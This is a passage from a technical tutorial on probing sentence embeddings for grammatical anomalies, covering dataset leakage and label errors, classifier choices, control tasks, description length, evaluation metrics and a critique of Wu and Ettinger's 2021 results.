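CoordInv appears to have a smaller leak. Averaged word vectors score 54.8% on it, which is more than nine standard errors above chance, although Conneau and colleagues describe this performance as random. Inverting two clauses leaves the words unchanged, so averaged vectors would have scored 50% if the test set had included both versions of every sentence.

Wu and Ettinger's comparison includes neither a word-pair baseline nor an untrained encoder, so their bag-of-words result can't show how much of a Mod-Noun score comes from unusual adjacent words such as "scarf yellow". The bag-of-words baseline also doesn't rule out the rough position of words as a cue.

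Word-based baselines are useful for other kinds of probe as well. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only word statistics scored 54.6%, so the hidden representations added nine points. With randomly shuffled training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, which shows that the training procedure alone didn't produce the probe's score.

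Two of Wang and colleagues' three perturbations, insertion and deletion, change the words in a sentence, so a classifier that sees only the words is not guaranteed to score 50% on their synthetic data. Insertion also leaves a strong clue. The program draws from a list in which each word occurs once, so "Krenz" is as likely to be inserted as "the", which produces sentences such as "They had to Krenz do it". A classifier could learn that sentences with rare, unrelated words are usually corrupted. Local shuffling keeps the words but can move capital letters, as in "you reading Spencer Have been?" An encoder that distinguishes capitals could register the misplaced one without registering the grammar. These clues would inflate a score on the synthetic sentences themselves, but they matter less for Wang and colleagues' main tests, which use sentences from independent collections.

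An encoder may also have seen the original sentences in training, but not the corrupted ones. A classifier could then separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Conneau and colleagues removed their probing sentences from the data on which they trained Skip-thoughts. This is harder for large models with undisclosed training data. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian minimal pairs, uses a statistical test to filter out sentences that models have probably seen. The test can miss some of these, and it may favour sentences with rare words, which would also make the benchmark harder.

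### When the label is wrong

Some perturbed sentences remain normal, such as those with reversed compounds or swaps of the "man bites dog" kind, and Wu and Ettinger do not report how often this happens. If a share q of the perturbed sentences is normal, a perfect error detector will be marked wrong on those sentences. Perturbed sentences make up half of the data, so the detector's accuracy falls by q/2. If q is 10%, a perfect detector scores 95%.

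Parser errors can change what a perturbation task tests, because the parser decides which words to move. Conneau and colleagues took the labels for five other tasks, such as tense and subject number, directly from a parser. One of them checked 200 sentences per task and found that the parser's labels were right in only 84% to 88% of cases. If the parser mistakes a verb for a noun in a perturbation task, the program will probably swap the wrong words and still produce a bad sentence. The label "perturbed" is then correct, but the error is not the one the researcher meant to test. The classifier may be just as accurate, but its score for "Mod-Noun" will partly measure the detection of random scrambling.

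Researchers can reduce such errors by discarding doubtful parses. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes a filter for finding particular constructions in web text. It parses each candidate five times with small random disturbances and requires a confidence above 0.75. Other filters remove website boilerplate, sentences with fewer than 4 or more than 60 tokens, and verbs such as "drive" mistagged as nouns. Together they cut the candidate pool by 30% to 45%. The remaining sentences are cleaner, but probably also simpler than ordinary text.

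The human scores in the table above estimate how many labels are wrong. Conneau and colleagues based them on 1,000 sentences from each corruption task, and kept only workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. This left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for BShift, but only 2.5 for SOMO and 2.9 for CoordInv, so the scores for those two tasks rest on majority votes among very few judges. They also reflect both wrong labels and judges' mistakes.

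A probe that scores higher than humans is suspect. One encoder had learned to reproduce the output of the parser that supplied the labels. It scored 95.1% on subject number, although only 88% of the labels were correct. Conneau and colleagues conclude that it had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

Language models can now check thousands of sentences at little cost. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the acceptability of 5,000 original and 5,000 corrupted sentences. It classified 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the corrupted sentences as acceptable. A probe that matched these judgments on every sentence would therefore score 93.72% on the dataset's own labels. A higher score would mean that the probe had detected traces of the corruption process beyond acceptability.

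The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so each group has 314 disagreements. This is a coincidence if the judge rated every sentence separately. It would happen automatically if the judge had chosen the better sentence of each pair, an easier task that gives weaker evidence that each label is right. The judge is also a language model, so it may miss some of the same errors as the models being tested.

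Manual inspection is slower but lets researchers see what kinds of mistakes occur. For *RuBLiMP*, about 2,235 of 2,350 checked pairs, or 95%, isolated the intended contrast. *ALEE* (2026), a collection of minimal pairs for testing embeddings, reports that 96% to 98% of pairs were judged grammatical in a check of 200 English pairs from each of three datasets. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, since four errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

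Whether an odd sentence counts as a mistake depends on the dataset's purpose. Some of *ALEE*'s role swaps produce nonsense, including one in which a team forces dark matter to darken. That pair is still valid because the test requires only a change of meaning. In a dataset that labels altered sentences ungrammatical, the same sentence would be mislabeled because it is grammatical.

### A checklist for someone else's dataset

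1. Read at least 200 random pairs. Count acceptable "perturbed" sentences and faulty "normal" ones separately, and note errors of an unintended type.
2. Look for duplicates across the training, development and test portions, including different versions of the same sentence.
3. Compare the words of each pair automatically. In a pure reordering task, both versions should contain the same words the same number of times.
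4. Train a classifier on averaged word vectors. With complete reordered pairs, accept only 50%. With unpaired sentences, allow for sampling error, and investigate scores below chance as well as above it.
5. If the perturbation changes word forms, count how often each form occurs under each label. Check common verbs individually, and hold some out of the training data.
6. Train a classifier on sentence length and another on word pairs. Inspect capitals, punctuation and spacing for traces of the editing program.
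7. Run an untrained encoder with the same architecture, vector size and pooling as the trained one. Credit the training only with the difference.
8. Find out how many judgments per sentence support the human score, and treat any probe that exceeds it as a possible sign of leakage.
9. Check whether the originals were in the encoder's training data. If nobody knows, repeat the test on text published after the encoder's training ended.

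## Extracting embeddings and training the classifier

Once the sentence pairs are ready, a researcher chooses how to turn each sentence into one vector and which classifier to use. Either choice can change the score even if the encoder stays the same.

### The encoders and their training

The five encoders in the main comparison by Wu and Ettinger differ in architecture and in the tasks that shaped their weights.

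| Encoder | Architecture | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Recurrent | Decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither |
| Skip-thoughts | Recurrent | Generate the sentences before and after a given sentence from a book |
| GenSen | Recurrent | The Skip-thoughts task, plus inference, translation and constituency parsing (working out how words group into phrases) |
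| BERT-large | Transformer | Fill in hidden words, and decide whether one passage follows another |
| RoBERTa-large | Transformer | Fill in hidden words only, with a fresh choice of hidden words each time a text recurs |

The version of BERT in the study lowercases all text, but RoBERTa distinguishes capitals, so only RoBERTa can be affected by a capital that a swap has misplaced. A researcher comparing the two should first correct the capitals or lowercase all the text.

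Recent studies mostly use decoder language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. Wang and colleagues probed six models with 1 to 9 billion weights, and Li and Kim probed 25 with 14 million to 14 billion. Both studies avoided chat versions. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their probes with the models' probabilities, which instruction training alters. Li and Kim were concerned that chat training might include explicit discussion of grammar.

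Embedding models built for search engines and similar applications usually start as pretrained transformers. Developers train them further so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors and unrelated texts get distant ones. A search for "man ride bike" should find the same pages as one for "man rides bike", so this training does little to preserve information about agreement errors and may remove it. A low probing score would therefore not show that the original transformer lacked the information. To find out, a researcher would have to probe the model before and after the extra training.

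### From many vectors to one

InferSent, Skip-thoughts and GenSen are designed to produce a sentence vector. With a transformer, the researcher has to choose a layer and a way to reduce that layer's token vectors to one.

Averaging the token vectors gives every position equal weight, which can dilute the effect of a local error. If an error changed only the vector for "ride", the average for a 10-token sentence would move by a tenth of that change, and the average for a 40-token sentence by a fortieth. In practice the dilution is smaller, because in a transformer the error also changes the vectors of other words. Wu and Ettinger used averages, although the first token worked about as well in their pilot experiments.

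That first token is a special marker that BERT adds to every input. BERT's next-sentence task used the marker's vector to classify the whole input, so training encouraged that vector to encode information about the whole input. RoBERTa has a similar marker but no next-sentence task, and nothing in its training directly required the marker to summarise the sentence. In a decoder, the first token's vector can't summarise the sentence because it can't depend on later tokens.

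The last token is the usual choice for decoders, partly because an average would include many vectors from before the error. But a decoder is trained to predict the next token from the last vector, so that vector may lose details that don't help with the prediction. Li and Kim's successful probes were on average more accurate at the word where the error became clear than at the final punctuation mark.

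The last vector also reflects which punctuation mark it belongs to. If one group contained more questions than the other, a classifier could use the question mark as a cue. Li and Kim removed this difference by subtracting each mark's mean vector from all the vectors for that mark.

The choice of layer matters too. Wu and Ettinger used the last layer, as did Li and Kim, who acknowledge that layer choice can substantially affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on development data, usually from the middle of the model. Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the score, since in a model with 42 layers, one may do well by chance. Concatenating all the layers avoids the choice but produces very long vectors. For Gemma-2-9B, which Wang and colleagues studied, the vectors have about 150,000 coordinates, more than their number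 of training sentences.

### Three classifiers

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of the embedding h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p(normal | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier answers "normal" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when w·h + b is positive. Training looks for the weights that minimise

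−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct labels yᵢ low probabilities. The second, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, so that the classifier relies less on accidental patterns in the training sentences. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, α, by trying values from 1/4 to 32 and keeping the one that worked best on development data. Before training, they rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this step, the penalty would weigh more heavily on coordinates with small values.

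A network with one hidden layer can also respond to combinations of coordinates:

p(normal | h) = σ(v·g(Wh + c) + b)

Each row of the matrix W defines one hidden unit, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. The function g makes the network nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and Ettinger used 512 hidden units. BERT-large embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, so a network of this form has about 525,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,025 for logistic regression. To limit overfitting, Wu and Ettinger used dropout, randomly switching off a quarter of the units during training, and early stopping, which ends training once the development score stops improving.

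The mass-mean probe is simpler than either. Li and Kim computed the mean embedding of the grammatical sentences, μ₁, and that of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and took the difference as the probe's direction:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀, p(grammatical | x) = σ(θ·x)

Here x is an embedding after subtraction of the overall mean. The probe answers "grammatical" when θ·x is positive.

Suppose two grammatical sentences have the embeddings (5, 1) and (3, 5), and two ungrammatical ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The class means are then (4, 3) and (2, 1), and their difference is θ = (2, 2). The overall mean is (3, 2).

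| Embedding | Label | After centring | θ·x | Probability of "grammatical" |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| (5, 1) | Grammatical | (2, −1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 5) | Grammatical | (0, 3) | 6 | 0.998 |
| (1, 2) | Ungrammatical | (−2, 0) | −4 | 0.02 |
| (3, 0) | Ungrammatical | (0, −2) | −4 | 0.02 |

All four answers are correct. Without centring, the scores would be 12, 16, 6 and 6, and the probe would classify every sentence as grammatical. For a new sentence at (2, 4), the centred vector is (−1, 2) and the score is 2, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

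The mass-mean probe needs no search for weights and has no penalty to tune, but it ignores how widely the points spread around their means. Suppose the grammatical sentences lie at (6, 1) and (−4, 1), and the ungrammatical ones at (4, −1) and (−6, −1). The second coordinate separates them perfectly. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so θ is again (2, 2), and the scores are 14, −6, 6 and −14. Two of the four answers are wrong because irrelevant variation in the first coordinate outweighs the difference in the second. Logistic regression could give the first coordinate a weight of zero and classify all four correctly. A failure of the mass-mean probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

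### How powerful should the classifier be?

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the subject's number and another for the verb's, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Sentences with correct agreement lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and sentences with errors lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can classify at most three of these four points correctly. Both class means are (0, 0), so the mass-mean probe's θ is zero and gives no direction. A network with two hidden units can separate the classes by computing ReLU(s + v) + ReLU(−s − v), where s and v are the two coordinates. This sum is 2 when subject and verb agree and 0 when they don't.

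It is debatable whether this embedding contains information about the error, because it encodes the two numbers but the classifier compares them. One could say that the network detected an error signal that the linear probe missed, or that it learned to check agreement itself. This ambiguity is a practical problem for Wu and Ettinger's study, where the hidden layer helped more on Agree-Shift than on any other task for all five encoders.

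#### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which assigns labels such as "noun" or "verb" to words, and with vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

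| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely hurt performance on the real task. Penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences could also improve selectivity. Dropout mostly did not improve it, and early stopping had little effect on tagging. Wu and Ettinger relied on dropout and early stopping to regularise their 512-unit network, so their logistic regression results are an important check on it.

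Selectivity can also change how embeddings compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it to guess the tags.

A simple probe is not always preferable. For the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The network's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it scored 0.7 points higher on the control task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may still want the network here, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

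Control tasks need some adaptation before they can be used for whole sentences. Words recur in the test data, so memorising their tags helps a probe, but whole sentences rarely recur. If every sentence had its own random label, even the most powerful probe would score about 50% on new sentences. One solution is to give each verb a random label and apply it to every sentence with that main verb. The control score would then measure how well the probe can exploit vocabulary.

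Li and Kim trained a "null" probe on shuffled labels. They ran each real and null probe 100 times on different samples and counted the real one as successful only if its mean accuracy exceeded the null probe's significantly and by at least five percentage points. This guards against chance results but doesn't measure how much the classifier can memorise.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All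 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, so they must have used more than position. In an anomaly study, a researcher could shuffle labels among sentences of the same length or from the same template.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still recommends selectivity and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That goes too far for anomaly detection. If misplaced capitals mark the corrupted sentences, a simple probe can score well on the real task and badly on the control task, so its selectivity will be high even though it has detected only capitals.

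*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. It tested a method that prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend entirely on word identity, which the model's vectors contain, so a high score on them can partly reflect the representation.

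#### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept powerful probes but measured how hard they were to train. They framed probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the embeddings make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message.

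In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1 | their embeddings)

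where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label costs one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9.

Without compression, the labels for 71,000 balanced sentences, about as many as in one of Wu and Ettinger's training sets, take 71,000 bits. Suppose that with encoder A, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 1% of the data, while with encoder B, the probability stays at 0.5 until the probe has trained on half the data and then rises to 0.9. The final accuracy is the same, but the encoded labels take about 11,400 bits with A and 40,900 with B. For anomaly data, both versions of a sentence should go into the same block, for the same reason that they belong in the same part of a train-test split.

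A second version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging task with a two-layer network. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length was also less sensitive to the probe's random starting weights. Changing these could reverse the order of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

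Code length is better than accuracy for comparing encoders that all score highly. Like selectivity, though, it does not rule out the use of surface cues. A misplaced capital is easy to learn from a few examples, so it would also give a short code.

#### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

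I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average loss below H(T | R), so subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the label. For balanced normal and perturbed sentences, H(T) is one bit. If a probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.4 bits, the embeddings contain at least about 0.6 bits of information about the label. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available. Whether the probe "learned the task" doesn't matter, since it can only do so from information in the representation.

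Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this argument. If an encoder gives every sentence a different vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vector, so the vector contains exactly as much information about grammaticality as the sentence does. This would also be true of an untrained encoder, but not of averaged word vectors, which discard word order. A perfect probe would therefore be evidence about English, but not about what most encoders have learned.

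Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly. The best solution to the random-tag task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so the task has little in common with natural language. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

Their own experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. In practice, a probe therefore measures what a particular classifier can extract from a particular number of examples.

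Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, and they agree that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that other programs can readily use. Code length is one way to measure this. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to applying a randomised control to the representations. It recommends choosing probes with either control instead of by their loss alone.

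For anomaly detection, ease of extraction is the more useful thing to measure. The words of a sentence are already enough to determine whether it contains a grammatical error, so the probe should test whether the encoder's embedding makes that error easier to detect.

### How much the design can change the result

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested how far conclusions depend on the classifier and the amount of training data, mainly whether the same encoders would score best under different settings. They compared seven encoders on nine English tasks, including tasks on swapped neighbouring words and subject-verb agreement. They used six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences and four classifiers: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and Naive Bayes (which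 treats the embedding's coordinates as independent).

With logistic regression, encoder scores at different training sizes had an average pairwise correlation of 0.81 and a minimum of 0.50. Naive Bayes was less consistent, with an average of 0.67 and a minimum of 0.29. Scores were least stable at training sizes of 2,000 and 100,000, although 100,000 is the default in SentEval, a widely used toolkit for evaluating sentence encoders.

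The choice of classifier mattered more. Scores from logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.79 with those from the network, but only 0.20 with those from Naive Bayes. A study that used Naive Bayes could therefore have recommended a different encoder. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences agreed best with the other settings overall, closely followed by logistic regression with 20,000.

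Eger and colleagues warn that this "region of stability" may not be a "region of truth", since most settings could share the same bias. They also compared only seven encoders, so one or two changes in rank could shift a correlation considerably.

They then used logistic regression with about 10,000 sentences for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most encoders, scores across tasks had little or no correlation with those in English. The encoders ranked similarly in English and all three other languages only on the task with swapped neighbouring words. On agreement, the English and Turkish rankings were negatively correlated. This may be partly because the program made errors by substituting another form of the verb, which in Turkish can leave the sentence correct. Even so, a researcher can't assume that the best encoder for English anomalies will also be the best for another language.

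### Defensible default settings

The settings below are a reasonable starting point for a new study. If two classifiers rank the encoders differently, the researcher should report both rankings.

| Decision | Default | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from BERT or a similar encoder | Average of the token vectors | Repeat with the first token |
| Vector from a decoder | Final punctuation mark | Use the same mark throughout, or centre each mark separately |
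| Vector from an embedding model | The developer's own method | Probe the original transformer too |
| Layer | Best layer on development data | Report the last layer as well |
| Scaling | Mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each coordinate, computed on training data only | Apply the same values to the test data |
| Main classifier | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty tuned on development data | Compare with a mass-mean probe |
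| Stronger classifier | One hidden layer with 10 to 50 units | Add 512 units for comparison with the 2021 results |
| Training size | 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, in complete pairs | Repeat with less and more data, or compute the online code length |
| Control task | A random label for each main verb | Shuffle labels within groups that share a suspected cue |
| Repetition | At least five random starts or samples | Report the spread as well as the mean |

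## Measuring which anomalies the classifier detects

A trained probe estimates the probability that each test sentence is normal. Researchers summarise these estimates in three common ways, and the same probe can get a perfect score on one measure and a mediocre score on another.

### Accuracy, pair accuracy and AUC

Suppose a probe scores three pairs of sentences, each a normal sentence followed by its corrupted version, as (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2).

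Single-sentence accuracy is the share of individual sentences that the probe labels correctly. It needs a score cut-off, usually 0.5. Here the probe accepts the corrupted sentence scored 0.8 and rejects the normal one scored 0.3, so it labels four of the six sentences correctly, or 67%.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the normal sentence scores higher than its partner. With f(s) as the score of sentence s, and s′ as its corrupted partner, the formula for N pairs is

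pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(sᵢ) > f(s′ᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All three pairs satisfy it, so pair accuracy is 100%.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, compares every normal sentence with every corrupted one, whether or not they belong to the same pair:

AUC = (1/(n₊n₋)) Σ Σ (1[f(s) > f(s′)] + ½ · 1[f(s) = f(s′)])

The sums run over the n₊ normal and n₋ corrupted sentences. The normal sentence at 0.9 scores higher than all three corrupted ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than one. The normal sentence therefore scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUC of 6/9, or 0.67. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one.

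Pair accuracy is so much higher because the two sentences in a pair share their topic, vocabulary and length. If the probe gives low scores to all sentences about tax law, this lowers both scores in a pair and leaves their order unchanged. Pair accuracy is therefore a sensitive test of whether an error shifts the score in the right direction at all, but someone reading a single sentence has no matching sentence to compare it with. Li and Kim report both kinds of accuracy for the same probe.

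AUC needs no cut-off, which helps when a probe is tested on a new collection of sentences. If all the normal sentences score between 0.3 and 0.4 and all the corrupted ones between 0.1 and 0.2, accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 50%, but the AUC is 1. Wang and colleagues chose AUC for unpaired sentences because string probabilities have no obvious cut-off and because some of their benchmarks contain unequal numbers of good and bad sentences.

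A classifier that uses averaged word vectors gives both versions of a reordered sentence the same score. Its single-sentence accuracy is then 50% and its AUC is 0.5, but its pair accuracy by the formula above is 0%, since neither sentence in a pair scores higher. Counting each tie as half correct, as AUC does, raises pair accuracy to 50%.

Wu and Ettinger report single-sentence accuracy. A score of 87.5% on paired data means that the probe misclassifies one sentence in eight. If all the errors fall in different pairs, a quarter of the pairs contain one error, and the probe may still rank the sentences in those pairs correctly. Pair accuracy could then be anywhere from 75% to 100%, so the 2021 scores are not directly comparable with pair accuracies from later studies.

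### Detection rates in 2021

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of both classifiers on all four tasks. "Linear" is logistic regression and "hidden" is the network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The results cover encoders published between 2015 and 2019, not current ones.

| Perturbation | Classifier | Averaged word vectors | InferSent | Skip-thoughts | GenSen | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
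| Mod-Noun | Linear | 50.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Mod-Noun | Hidden | 50.0 | 50.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Verb-Ob | Linear | 50.0 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Verb-Ob | Hidden | 50.0 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| SubN-ObN | Linear | 50.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 85.5 |
| SubN-ObN | Hidden | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 | 62.3 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| Agree-Shift | Linear | 55.3 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 83.8 | 91.7 |
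| Agree-Shift | Hidden | 56.5 | 73.2 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 87.5 | 92.3 |

With about 8,900 test sentences per task, the standard error of each score is between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

RoBERTa scores highest on every task and BERT second highest. Verb-Ob is the easiest anomaly for every encoder except InferSent, which does slightly better on Agree-Shift. With the hidden layer, SubN-ObN is the hardest for all five encoders.

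The two transformers' advantage depends heavily on the anomaly. With the hidden layer, BERT leads the best recurrent encoder by 3.3 points on Mod-Noun, 5.8 on Verb-Ob, 11.8 on Agree-Shift and 18.9 on SubN-ObN. GenSen nearly matches BERT on misplaced modifiers but barely detects swapped nouns, a difference that an average over the four tasks would hide.

### Is a linear classifier enough?

For the three reordering tasks, a weighted sum of the coordinates captures most of what the network can extract about word order. The hidden layer adds between 0.1 and 0.7 points with BERT and RoBERTa, and a little more with Skip-thoughts, up to 2.4 points on Mod-Noun.

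InferSent scores lower with the hidden layer than with a linear classifier, falling from 57.6% to 50.7% on Mod-Noun and from 56.5% to 50.0% on SubN-ObN. Wu and Ettinger suggest that its weak signals may be better suited to linear extraction. But a network with 512 hidden units can closely imitate a linear classifier, so the lower scores point to a problem with training, such as early stopping at a poor solution. A network that gave every sentence the same answer would score exactly 50%. The linear scores are more than ten standard errors above chance, so InferSent's embeddings do contain some information about both anomalies, although the main text of the 2021 study, which relies on the network, places the encoder at chance.

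Agreement is the disputed case. Wu and Ettinger write that most encoders show "large improvements" on Agree-Shift with the hidden layer, and conclude that agreement errors are less accessible to a linear probe. Their own table gives these gains:

| Encoder | Gain on Agree-Shift (points) | Share of linear probe's errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| InferSent | 0.8 | 3% |
| Skip-thoughts | 2.8 | 10% |
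| GenSen | 2.2 | 8% |
| BERT | 3.8 | 23% |
| RoBERTa | 0.6 | 7% |

The claim is right about the direction of the change, but "large" is a fair description only for BERT, which makes nearly a quarter fewer errors, and not for most encoders. Averaged word vectors also gain 1.2 points, more than InferSent or RoBERTa, so part of the improvement may come from better use of individual verb forms.

Unless the linear probe is using some other cue, BERT and RoBERTa embeddings already encode much of the comparison between subject and verb. If they only stored the grammatical numbers of the subject and verb in separate coordinates, a linear probe could not exceed about 75%, but it reaches 83.8% on BERT and 91.7% on RoBERTa. The recurrent encoders stay below 75%, but they probably don't store the two grammatical numbers cleanly either, or the hidden layer would have helped them far more.

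### Why some anomalies are easier to detect

Wu and Ettinger compared Mod-Noun with Verb-Ob to isolate the effect of hierarchical level. Every encoder detects Verb-Ob better with either classifier. With the hidden-layer classifier, the difference ranges from 7.7 points for GenSen to 21.9 for InferSent. Wu and Ettinger suggest that an anomaly may be more accessible when it affects a larger domain of the sentence.

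Level alone cannot explain the ranking, because SubN-ObN affects the largest domain and has the lowest scores. The difference between Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob has other possible explanations too. Verb-Ob moves a whole object phrase, which may be many words long, so it disturbs more of the text. The two tasks also use different sentences, because each uses sentences that contain its own target structure. Finally, acceptable compounds such as "bus school" may lower the Mod-Noun scores. If they made up 10% of the perturbed sentences, a perfect detector would score five points lower, while the difference between the two tasks for RoBERTa is 7.8 points.

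A fairer test would match the size of the swap. For example, changing "Men ride bikes" to "Men bikes ride" moves one word past one other word, as does changing "yellow scarf" to "scarf yellow". If Verb-Ob remained easier to detect with one-word objects and with verbs in the middle of the sentence, the case for hierarchical level as the explanation would be much stronger.

Wu and Ettinger suspect that scores on SubN-ObN are low because the task requires world knowledge. That would explain why BERT and RoBERTa lead, since they were trained on much larger and more varied text. InferSent's low score is then puzzling, because it was trained to judge what follows from a sentence, but Wu and Ettinger point to earlier findings that simple heuristics can solve much of that task.

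The world-knowledge explanation is plausible, but the transformers differ from the recurrent encoders in architecture and training objective as well as data. Grammar may also contribute, because some swaps create number errors such as "a men", and the transformers are much better at detecting agreement errors. A useful control would be events that are equally plausible with the roles swapped, such as a lawyer saving an author. Neither version is anomalous, so a probe that still separated them would be detecting some trace of the swapping procedure.

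#### Training objective

Explicit training in syntax does not appear to be necessary for detecting these anomalies. GenSen was trained on parsing as well as the Skip-thoughts task, yet it clearly beats Skip-thoughts only on Mod-Noun, by 8.4 points, and scores a point lower on Agree-Shift. BERT and RoBERTa weren't trained on parsing, and they beat both. GenSen was also trained on inference and translation, so even its advantage on Mod-Noun can't be attributed to parsing alone.

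More direct training might help. ELECTRA is a transformer that reads text in which a second network has replaced some words, and learns to mark each word as original or replaced, which is a form of anomaly detection. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, trained linear probes on frozen embeddings from ELECTRA and three other transformers. The table shows their results for averaged token vectors on tasks related to the 2021 anomalies.

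| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.936 | 0.935 |
| Agreement with regular plurals | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Agreement across a distracting noun | 0.537 | 0.573 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Swapped arguments | 0.974 | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.978 |

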